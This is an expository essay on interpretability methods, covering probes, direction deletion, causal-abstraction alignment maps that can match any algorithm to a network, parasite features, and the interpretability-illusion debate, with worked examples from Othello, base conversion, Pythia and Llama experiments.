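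In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared networks with each other instead of using board probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and fitted linear maps from one model's activations for a game to another's. The activations matched closely, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence than probing. That seems too generous, because two networks that had each stored only the list of moves could also match closely. The similarity shows that the models have something in common, but not that it's the board.

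### Digits in other bases

A decoded state can fit a task just as neatly and still fail a test of use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to read a number N, a base B and a position D, and to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. Positions count from 0 at the right. For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313, so the digit at position 2 is 3. The formula is

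⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. This suggests an algorithm with several steps. For the example, one computes 7² = 49, then 500/49 ≈ 10.2, rounds down to 10, and takes the remainder after division by 7, which is 3.

Numbers ranged from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on average for numbers and bases held out of training.

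The researchers then used linear probes to look for the intermediate results. They scored each probe by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The network reads N, B and D in that order, and each position can draw on earlier ones, so the activations at D's position can depend on all three numbers. At that position, a probe predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 after the first layer. Two layers later, N/Bᴰ could be predicted with an R² of 0.96, both before and after rounding. The final answer was easiest to predict late in the network at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94, so all these values appeared roughly where the algorithm would put them.

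Untrained networks weakened this evidence, because some of the quantities could be decoded nearly as well from networks with random weights as from trained ones. For N/Bᴰ and its rounded value, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D did much worse than decoding from the untrained networks, with an R² between 0.25 and 0.50, so the random layers must have made the quantities easier to decode, as the wide random layer did for XOR.

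The data may also have helped the probes. The examples used ten bases, and D never exceeds 9, so there were at most 100 different values of Bᴰ. A linear probe reading 384 activations can fit almost any values to so few cases if the network keeps them distinct, much as a perceptron could fit 40 recordings from the water tank. Testing on held-out examples doesn't prevent this, because the researchers split the examples at random and the same pair of B and D could appear in both the training and test sets.

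### Changing what the output receives

If the network follows the algorithm the way the probes suggest, the output positions should receive something like N/Bᴰ from D's position. To test this, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention between D's position and the output. Accuracy fell to 73% when they blocked it in the first two layers and to 32% when they blocked it in all ten. Blocking only the last six layers had almost no effect. The output therefore depends mainly on what it receives from D's position in the early layers, although the quotients are most readable in slightly later ones.

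Blocking shows that the connection matters but not what it carries. To find out, they ran the network on a second prompt, the donor, and replaced what the output positions read from D's position with what they would have read in the donor run. The rest of the original run stayed the same until the replacement affected it. Each donor differed from the original in only one of the three numbers and had a different right answer. Averaged over the three networks, the results were:

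| Number that differed in the donor | Network gave the original answer | Network gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original input is a request for position 2 of 500 in base 7 and the donor input is a request for position 2 of 600. The quotient at D's position changes from about 10.2 to about 12.2. If the output relied on that quotient, the replacement should change the answer from 3 to 5, but the results suggest that it wouldn't. The output depends on the requested position at D, but not on the other information the probes can read there.

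Darade and Thorat found similar evidence when they searched for the connections the networks need. They kept only about a fifth of the candidate connections in each network, and accuracy was still 93.4%. N, B and D reached the output through the remaining connections mostly by separate paths, which suggests that the network combines them at the output.

The researchers tested and rejected the hypothesis that the network computes the quotient N/Bᴰ at D's position and passes it on. The network could still compute some version of the formula at the output positions, where they didn't analyze the computation in detail. They offer a plausible explanation for why the quotient is readable at D's position anyway. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that are useful at the output may also run at D's position as a by-product.

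Measuring the probes' selectivity wouldn't have settled this either, since training can put a quantity into the activations without the output ever receiving it.

### Deleting one direction isn't enough

Many researchers test whether a network uses a property by deleting the direction their probe found. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this usually leaves the property in place, so researchers can't conclude that the network needs the property if it then fails at the task, or that it doesn't need the property if its performance is unchanged.

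In his example, a network stores the same value y in two activations, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the rest of the network reads the first copy, the network fails at the task even though y is still there, whereas if it reads the second, its output doesn't change even though it needs y. Barez and colleagues had warned about second copies in general terms, and Jiang measured how often deletion leaves the property readable.

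He trained small networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and combining rearrangements of three objects. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained after he deleted one direction scored within 0.02 of the original. On the bracket task, the deletion could still reduce a network's accuracy by nearly a third. On the other two tasks it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, and a drop that small would usually count as evidence that the networks don't use the property.

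Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe and deleted its direction, training each new probe on what remained, until no linear probe could beat chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the parity and rearrangement tasks, removing all these directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. So the networks did depend on the information the probes could read, and the small effect of deleting a single direction had been misleading.

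The bracket results are harder to interpret, because deleting 100 random directions also did serious damage there. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and in most combinations at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance. One clean negative result came from the parity task, where a recurrent-style network called Mamba performed no worse after Jiang removed 23 directions, by which point a new probe scored 51.4% (chance is 50%). That network could evidently solve the task without parity being linearly readable at that layer.

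This problem is less serious for the Othello edits, which didn't depend on removing every copy of the board. After the edits, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board, and an incomplete deletion wouldn't cause that. If the edits had failed, though, a second copy could have been the reason.

Successful edits have a different weakness. Jiang cites a 2024 paper by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed that editing a chosen part of the activations can change the output as if a property had changed, but through a normally dormant pathway. The good results on thousands of Othello positions don't fully rule this out. Darade and Thorat are less exposed to this problem because they replaced everything the output reads from D's position, so they didn't have to choose a direction within the activations.

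## Any algorithm mapped onto any network: the 2025 result on alignment maps

Darade and Thorat were testing a single connection, so they could replace everything that passed through it. Testing whether a network runs a whole algorithm requires a finer test, because someone has to choose which part of the activations stands for each of the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network runs an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under this theory, with no limits on how the parts are chosen, practically any network runs any algorithm that solves the same task.

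### Swapping one variable

Consider the task of deciding whether the relation between the first two of four bits (equal or different) is the same as the relation between the last two. One algorithm uses two internal variables. L is 1 if the first two bits are equal, R is 1 if the last two are equal, and the answer is yes if L = R. Psychologists use a version with pairs of pictures. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace it to David Premack's 1983 work and note that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not.

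They also describe a small network with hand-set weights that solves the problem. In a version for bits, four units in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The later layers add the first two units to get a, add the last two to get b, and output max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), where 0 means yes.

The decoding map is easy to guess. L is 1 when the first two units are equal, and R is 1 when the last two are. To test the guess, one runs the network on a "source" input, records the first two units, and writes their values into a run on a different "base" input:

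| Run | Input bits | L | R | First layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) |
| Base with L from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

Without a swap, the base and source inputs both give no. When L comes from the source and R from the base, the algorithm predicts yes, and the network outputs yes. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs match on every swap, including swaps of both variables at once. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 swaps of L alone, 256 of R alone and 4,096 of both. The outputs match on all of them because the network's later layers depend only on a and b.

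### Alignment maps

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in units of its own. Suppose a layer holds two variables u and v, but one unit holds (u + v)/√2 and the other holds (u − v)/√2. Overwriting either unit changes both variables. Adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives u back, and subtracting them instead gives v, so a researcher can convert to these new coordinates, overwrite u there, and convert back. The conversion is an alignment map, written φ. A swap then has four steps:

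1. Run the network on the base and source inputs up to some layer, which gives activation vectors h and s.
2. Compute φ(h) and φ(s).
3. Copy the coordinates that stand for the chosen variable from φ(s) into φ(h).
4. Apply the inverse map φ⁻¹ to the result and run the remaining layers from there.

The map has to be invertible so that nothing changes when nobody swaps anything, since φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h.

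Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search. They freeze the network, generate many swaps, and compute the algorithm's answer for each. Gradient descent then adjusts φ to make the network give those answers. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work with a trained network on the equality task found no group of individual units that would serve as L and R, but that rotating the activations was enough.

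The question of whether a probe reads a property or computes it also applies to interventions, which many researchers hoped would settle it. The alignment map φ learns from the algorithm's answers much as a probe learns from labels, and every swap applies both φ and its inverse to the activations. If φ is flexible enough, it could do the computation itself, as a probe could.

### What the theorem assumes

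The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns swaps whose values come from actual runs of the network, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. It makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list all the inputs, even if the list never ended | True of text and digital images, though not of arbitrary real numbers |
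| Distinct activations | At every layer, different inputs produce different activations | Proved for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision |
| Reachable answers | At every layer and for every answer, some activation vector makes the remaining layers give that answer | Language models may be unable to rank certain words first, but this seems rare |
| Enough room | Each variable can have its own unit, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with a unit to spare in every layer | Likely for large networks and ordinary algorithms |
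| Correct answers | The network solves the task | False of untrained networks |

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which the network passes every swap. So "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right answers and fits into the network. A network that solves the equality task can count as using any such algorithm to solve it, but unlike the waterfall, it can't count as playing chess.

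### How the map comes to carry the algorithm

The proof builds the map layer by layer, and the four-bit task is small enough to show how. Suppose one layer only copies the four bits, as network A did with its two, and the later layers compute the answer without ever comparing the first two bits by themselves. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading the bits in binary, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 1, 0, 1, 1 is 11.

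The alignment map replaces each activation vector with one that has the input's number in every coordinate, so the vector for input 13 becomes (13, 13, 13, 13). The first coordinate stands for L, but it contains the whole input. The decoding map computes L by recovering the four bits from the number and comparing the first two.

Swapping L from input 11 into a run on input 13 gives (11, 13, 13, 13). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation vector that isn't already in use. The proof uses a vector from which the later layers give the same answer as the algorithm. Here L is 0 for input 11 and R is 0 for input 13, so the algorithm answers yes. A vector extremely close to the one for 0, 0, 0, 0 would therefore work. Each of the 16 × 15 = 240 such mixtures needs its own vector, and there are always enough, because all vectors sufficiently close to one that gives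 a clear yes also give a yes.

A different algorithm first stores only the first bit, then does everything else in one step. The first bit is 1 in both inputs, so under this algorithm the same swap should leave the answer at no. The map for this algorithm sends the mixture (11, 13, 13, 13) to a "no" vector instead. The same network gets a perfect score for both algorithms.

Building the map requires running the algorithm on all 240 mixtures first, just as labeling the waterfall requires knowing the chess moves. The network provides a distinct state for each input, at least one state that leads to each answer, and correct answers when nobody interferes with it, regardless of which algorithm one wants to find.

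The proof also gets around the safeguard that Chalmers proposed against Putnam, which relied on the parts of a physical system being unable to each keep a record of all the others for long. In the proof, every coordinate does keep such a record, and there is always space for it because a real number has infinitely many digits. A computer can't store numbers with infinitely many digits, and a 32-bit number can take at most about 4.3 billion values. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in the proof to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map, so they tested that separately.

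### Maps trained on small networks

The main experiments used the equality task with lists of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 in place of bits. The network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of new inputs correctly. The experiments covered three algorithms. The first starts by computing both L and R, the second computes only L, and the third only copies the first list. Each then finishes in one step.

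The 2025 paper compares three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and a search picks the best units for each variable. The linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The nonlinear map is a reversible neural network. Each of its layers splits a vector into halves p and q, replaces p with p + F(q), and then replaces q with q + G(p), using the new p. F and G are small trained networks. Subtracting in the opposite order undoes the layer, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are. The version in the main comparison had ten such layers, so it was deeper than the network it was meant to interpret.

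The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the algorithms that use L, or L and R, scored well in the first two layers and much worse in the third, which suggests that the network computes the comparisons early and then merges them. With nonlinear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they no longer provided this evidence about where the network keeps L and R.

They then applied the maps to the first layer of a network with random weights, and the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%. This was the best of five runs, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem assumes a network that solves the task. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the network was trained.

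A related experiment is more informative, because the researchers knew the right answer. Let P, Q and S be three comparisons between pairs of lists. The task is to output (P and Q) or (Q and S), which is logically the same as Q and (P or S). One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and S" and joins them with an OR. The other computes Q and "P or S" and joins them with an AND. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to pass swaps for the first algorithm, with its variables in fixed units of the second layer, and trained another in the same way for the second algorithm. Then they froze both networks and looked for each algorithm in each:

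| Network trained to run | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | Linear | Perfect | About 75% |
| Two ANDs, then OR | Nonlinear | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| One OR, then AND | Linear | Perfect | About 65% |
| One OR, then AND | Nonlinear | Perfect | Perfect |

The nonlinear maps couldn't distinguish the algorithm that the researchers had trained into the network from one they hadn't.

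### Maps trained on language models

The larger experiments used indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person's name. Replacing this variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver is in the other position should switch the model's answer to the other name in the original sentence.

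Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with released copies from many points in training. The models had from 31 million to 410 million weights, and the researchers swapped half of the coordinates at a middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with all four, and alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random. For the two smaller models, alignment was somewhat lower after full training than before it. The researchers suggest that these models' activations become concentrated along a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

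The 2025 study followed the 410-million-weight model through its training. The model began to solve the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every step, starting from the random weights. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip near step 1,000, and maps of one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's accuracy.

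A model that only guesses between two names can score 100% because the map can correct its answers. Suppose half the swaps take the variable from a sentence with the same pattern as the base sentence, so the algorithm's variable keeps its value. The model's ordinary answer is wrong in about half of these cases, but with a perfect IIA its answer after the swap is always right. The map must therefore have corrected the wrong answers, even though the swapped-in value was the same. The theorem needs a network that solves the task because swapping an input's activations with themselves leaves them unchanged. A wrong answer would stay wrong, and no map could be perfect on a test that included such swaps.

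An IIA higher than the network's ordinary accuracy is a sign that the map is contributing answers. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found IIAs this high even with linear maps.

### Where the maps failed

In the equality task, the algorithm that begins by storing a copy of the first list stayed near 50% (chance for a yes-or-no answer) with every kind of map. After a swap, this algorithm requires comparing all four numbers from one input with a list from another, whereas the other algorithms only require the network to track one or two bits.

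The theorem guarantees a perfect map for this algorithm too, so the researchers investigated why the trained map fell short. When trained on the full set of 1,280,000 swaps, the map stayed below 55% accuracy even on those swaps, but with only 1,000 training swaps it exceeded 99% on them. It had enough capacity to memorise a thousand answers but not a million. The activations apparently contained the necessary information, since no two of 1,280,000 sampled inputs produced the same activations.

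However, training had made some of this information hard to use. In the trained network's third layer, the closest pair of activation vectors with the same values of L and R was about 45 times closer than the closest pair with different values, compared with about 2 times in the raw input. Training had moved inputs with the same L and R close together, and the map separated them poorly. The algorithm that fared worst therefore relied on a variable that the network had nearly discarded, which is some evidence that a learned map with limited capacity still depends on what the network computes.

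The second failure came when the test sentences used new names. In the main language experiments, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could find no alignment for the 410-million-weight model with random weights, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map reasonably good. This is the clearest difference between the trained and untrained models in any of the experiments with nonlinear maps. A network with random weights gives each name an unrelated code, so training a map on "Juana" doesn't help it handle a name that wasn't in the training sentences. A trained model presumably treats different names in similar ways, which lets the map work on new ones.

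Other failures were hard to interpret. Five copies of the 410-million-weight model were trained from different starting weights, and the researchers could not align one of them even though it had learned the task. They attribute this to the training of the map, which they had little computing time to tune.

### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues recognised the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They respond by defining implementation relative to a class C of permitted maps. A system implements an algorithm relative to C if some map in C re-expresses the system so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. This condition is demanding if C contains only rotations, but if C contains every invertible map, then under the theorem's assumptions every network implements every algorithm for its task.

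They accept that consequence. They start from the view that explaining a system means knowing what makes a difference to it, how to control it, and what it would do if things were otherwise. By that standard the theorem's maps have no defect, because they give perfect control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. They compare the theorem with results in control theory and elsewhere, usually presented as good news, which show that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a matching internal structure.

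But they also give an example that makes their minimal notion look too generous. Suppose a network for the four-bit task has two internal units. D₁ holds L. D₂ holds the final answer, which the network computes from all four bits in one step, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the network computes R, and D₁ has no effect on the output. Now re-express the units as

(D₁, D₂) → (D₁, 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise).

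The answer is yes exactly when L = R, so L equals the answer exactly when R is 1. The second new coordinate is therefore R. For a base input with L = 1 and R = 0, the units hold (1, 0) and the new coordinates are also (1, 0). Swapping in L = 0 changes the new coordinates to (0, 0), which the inverse map converts to unit values of (0, 1). The output changes from no to yes, as the algorithm predicts. The network passes every swap, but the inverse map performs the algorithm's last step, comparing L with R.

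Geiger and colleagues say that people might well refuse to attribute the algorithm to this network. They attribute this reluctance to what people expect of a good explanation, and use "implement" for the weaker relation. This usage is useful because it makes everyone state which maps they allow. The appeal to control is less convincing, because writing the desired answer directly into D₂ would control the network just as well, so describing it in terms of L and R gives its operator no additional control.

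If a network represents the variables of whatever algorithm it implements, then a network that implements every algorithm, as the generous notion allows, represents nearly everything. Its errors also become hard to identify. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and answers wrongly. An algorithm with the same mistake built in describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network has misrepresented nothing. Calling the answer an error requires preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that simpler algorithms may deserve the preference because they predict better.

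They argue that an explanation must also predict what a system will do on other inputs and after more training, since researchers see only a small sample of its behaviour and most tasks have no complete definition. If a child solves the picture task with shapes and faces by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. If she fails, the explanation was wrong. An algorithm found through a gerrymandered map doesn't support such predictions.

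They overstate one result when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the theorem's maps. Such networks did fail on the algorithm that stores a copy of the first list, but in most of the other tests they learned near-perfect maps, including for models with random weights.

### Linear maps or new inputs

The obvious alternative is to permit only linear maps. This gives the intuitive result for the network with D₁ and D₂, because no linear map can pass every swap. After a linear map and a swap, the value in D₂ would be a weighted sum of numbers from the two runs, and a threshold on that sum would have to compute the parity of three bits, which is impossible. Linear maps also identified the right algorithm in the networks trained to run a known one, where nonlinear maps failed. But this was an easy test for linear maps, because the researchers had trained those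 networks to keep each variable in its own units, so even the identity map succeeded.

A linear map can miss an algorithm that a network does run. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction gave the symbol and its order of magnitude gave the position. Every occurrence of a symbol therefore lay on the same line in activation space. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable that needs a nonlinear map, but most searches have used only linear maps. Linear maps can also produce false positives by combining unrelated directions.

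Testing on new inputs requires no assumptions about how networks encode variables, but how much it proves depends on the inputs. The nonlinear maps in the AND and OR experiment were tested on 10,000 swaps that weren't in their training data, and they still matched the network to the wrong algorithm. A map that has learned to run the algorithm itself can pass on new samples of the same kind, just as a probe that has learned to tag words can pass on new sentences.

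Testing on new names is harder, and passing that test is evidence that the trained Pythia model does something useful with names. It is evidence for this particular algorithm only once rival algorithms have failed the same test.

Geiger and colleagues want a stronger kind of generalisation than a high IIA on new swaps. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that used linear maps to find a model's internal variables and then predicted how the model would do on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira when the original examples had been in another currency. The model answers these variants by itself, with no map applied to its activations, so the map can't supply the answer. This is the best test on offer, but two algorithms that both solve a task predict the same outputs wherever the model is right, so only the model's mistakes can favour one over the other.

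Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is independent reason to think that a property is linearly encoded, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, as in earlier work on probes. Their Pythia results show what such a trade-off might look like. The eight-layer map scored near perfectly from the start of the model's training, while maps of one or two layers became perfect only later. The simpler maps improved because of training, and reporting only the best map's score would hide that improvement.

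### Comparing networks without an algorithm

Researchers can avoid choosing an alignment map by asking whether two networks run the same algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to do this, starting from the principle that two descriptions of a network are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

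The method makes altered copies of each of the two networks by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the copies should still run the same algorithm. It then measures how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's, and uses this to check whether each network is closer to its own altered copy than to the other network. If the networks run different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own copy. If they run the same one, this should happen only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

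They tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to tell whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count, turned each into a transformer by hand, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score also reflected how similar the procedures were.

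Earlier researchers had traced the components involved in indirect object identification and found that Pythia models of different sizes work alike, and differently from the GPT-2 family. Sun and Toneva got average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why.

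This procedure doesn't use any algorithm's answers, so a map can't learn them. But it still allows only linear transformations, so two networks that run the same algorithm with differently curved encodings would probably look unrelated. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose using the procedure to carry an interpretation of a small model over to a large one, but somebody still has to choose a map to interpret the small model.

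## Linear maps that join unrelated directions: the 2026 result on parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can produce a false match with almost no computation. The map only has to join two directions in activation space that the network keeps apart. Linear maps had seemed safe after the 2025 theorem, because the false matches in that theorem depend on maps that can compute a great deal.

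### A neuron with no outgoing connections

The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that gets English verbs right. In one of its layers, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A negative value n along this direction leads to "is" and a positive value leads to "are". A copy of the model has one extra neuron in that layer, whose value g is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

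Consider the absurd algorithm "masculine subjects take *is*, feminine subjects take *are*". The model doesn't follow it, but an alignment map can make it look as if it does. The map replaces g and n with their sum and difference, which, apart from scale, turns the two axes by 45 degrees. The experimenter then swaps the sum from one sentence into another. Both subjects here are singular, so n is the same for both, say −½:

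| Run | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −½ | −1½ | −½ | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −½ | ½ | 1½ | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | ½ | ½ | −½ | are |

In the last run, half the difference between the two new coordinates gives n = ½, so the verb becomes "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. The opposite swap gives the woman n = −1½ and leaves the verb as "is", as the algorithm also predicts.

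Swapping g alone would do nothing because no later part of the model reads the neuron, and swapping n alone would do nothing because n is the same in both sentences. Only swapping the combined coordinate, which the map created, has an effect.

Sutter and colleagues call a direction like g discriminative because every input with the property lies above some threshold along it and every input without the property lies below minus that threshold. A direction like n is a steering direction because pushing the activations far enough one way along it produces one output and far enough the other way produces another. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction that has no causal connection to it in the network. Real models often separate their inputs by properties that don't matter to the task, even though they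 have no artificial gender neuron.

### How strong the signal has to be

When an experimenter swaps a single coordinate, any linear alignment map comes down to two vectors, r and w. If h is the activation vector of the base run and s that of the source run, the edited vector is

h + ((s − h) · r) w.

The edit measures the difference between the two runs along r and moves the base run along w. In a rotation, r and w must be the same unit vector, so that vector has to point partly along the gender direction and partly along the number direction. The edit then moves n by at most half the difference in g. In the table, it can move n by 1, which is enough to make n positive. If g were only ±0.3, it could move n by only 0.3, and n would stay negative.

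A general linear map doesn't have this limit. It can use the gender direction as r and put any weight λ on the number direction in w. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map works, for directions at right angles, if λ lies between

(M + t) / 2m and gap / spread.

The threshold for steering is t, the threshold that separates the two classes is m, and M is the largest size of any input's value along the steering direction. The gap is the smallest distance between an input's value and the steering threshold, and the spread is the largest difference in discriminative values within one class. A swap between classes always changes the output above the lower limit, and a swap within a class never changes it below the upper limit. Suppose the gender values lie between 0.27 and 0.33 in size, n is −0.5 for every sentence, and the steering threshold is 0.1. The limits are then about 1.1 and 6.7,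 which leaves a wide range of linear maps that work where the rotation failed.

Rotations can also find parasite features, but the sufficient conditions are stricter. The threshold m must exceed M + t, so the network has to separate the irrelevant property by a wide margin compared with its ordinary values along the steering direction. The spreads within a class along the two directions must add up to less than twice the gap. A rotation might still find a parasite feature when these conditions aren't met.

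Both proofs assume that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped. This assumption is false for the gender rule. After a swap between two sentences about women, the verb stays "is", while the absurd algorithm requires "are". The gender rule therefore cannot pass every swap, though it can pass all the swaps between men and women.

### Gender and verbs, carries and tens

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear step to two of the new coordinates, one of which the experimenter swaps. In practice this step only stretched or shrank the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular axes, so it added three adjustable numbers.

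They first tried the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. The score was the natural log of the factor by which a swap multiplied the odds of the verb that the rule predicts. Maps with the extra step had a strong effect, and rotations had a weaker one. Genuine agreement between subject and verb scored 4.3 in the same model. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with the extra step and 2.03 with a rotation (factors of about 17 and 8). In GPT2-medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46, so the extra step wasn't needed in that model.

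They also trained a map on one-sentence reviews so that the topic (food or entertainment) would control whether Llama 3.1 8B calls the review positive. Swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended label by 37 on average. The test reviews, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. In the 2025 experiments, maps fitted to a model with random weights failed when the names changed, but a parasite feature still works on new words if the model represents the irrelevant property in a general way.

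The addition result is more likely to mislead researchers than the gender result, since it is implausible that gender decides the verb. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable if their sum exceeds 9, and then adds the carry to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, and an earlier benchmark had found no rotation that matched the carry variable. With the extra step, Sutter and colleagues found a match, which worked best at layer 20. If they had reported only this match, they would have seemed to have found the model's carry variable.

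They then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by a different number, from 1 to 9. With 3, for instance, the swap should turn 91 into 88, which makes no sense as arithmetic. All nine versions reached at least 96.6% accuracy. This is a control task for alignment maps, much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags for probes. If the map does about as well on a nonsensical algorithm as on a sensible one, its score on the sensible one is not evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

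In a second check, the researchers moved test prompts to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the regions where the answer rose or fell by ten were separated along the other. For genuine verb agreement, the two patterns lined up, and singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs.

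Deleting the plane from the activations left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. So the model adds almost as well without this plane. This check is the weakest of the three, because models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues point out, and because a property often survived the deletion of one direction in Jiang's experiments.

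These checks are good evidence that the map didn't find the carry variable the model uses, if it uses one. The model could still have a carry variable, perhaps encoded nonlinearly.

### The dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda began a related argument in 2023 with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which describes what they call an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network whose three hidden units hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't.

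Suppose someone swaps the sum of the first two units from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of a run on 5, although only the third unit carries the signal in a normal run.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the Pythia experiments. A direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward layer seemed to record which name came first. Swapping along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. They then discarded the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, which should make no difference if the direction is genuine. The effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping all the layer's hidden units at once slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream, the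 running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the corresponding test, with 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in ways that the next weights ignore, so a faithful direction can lie partly in the ignored region. To show this, they applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Putting this unit's value from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of 5, but discarding the ignored part of the direction gives only 1.8.

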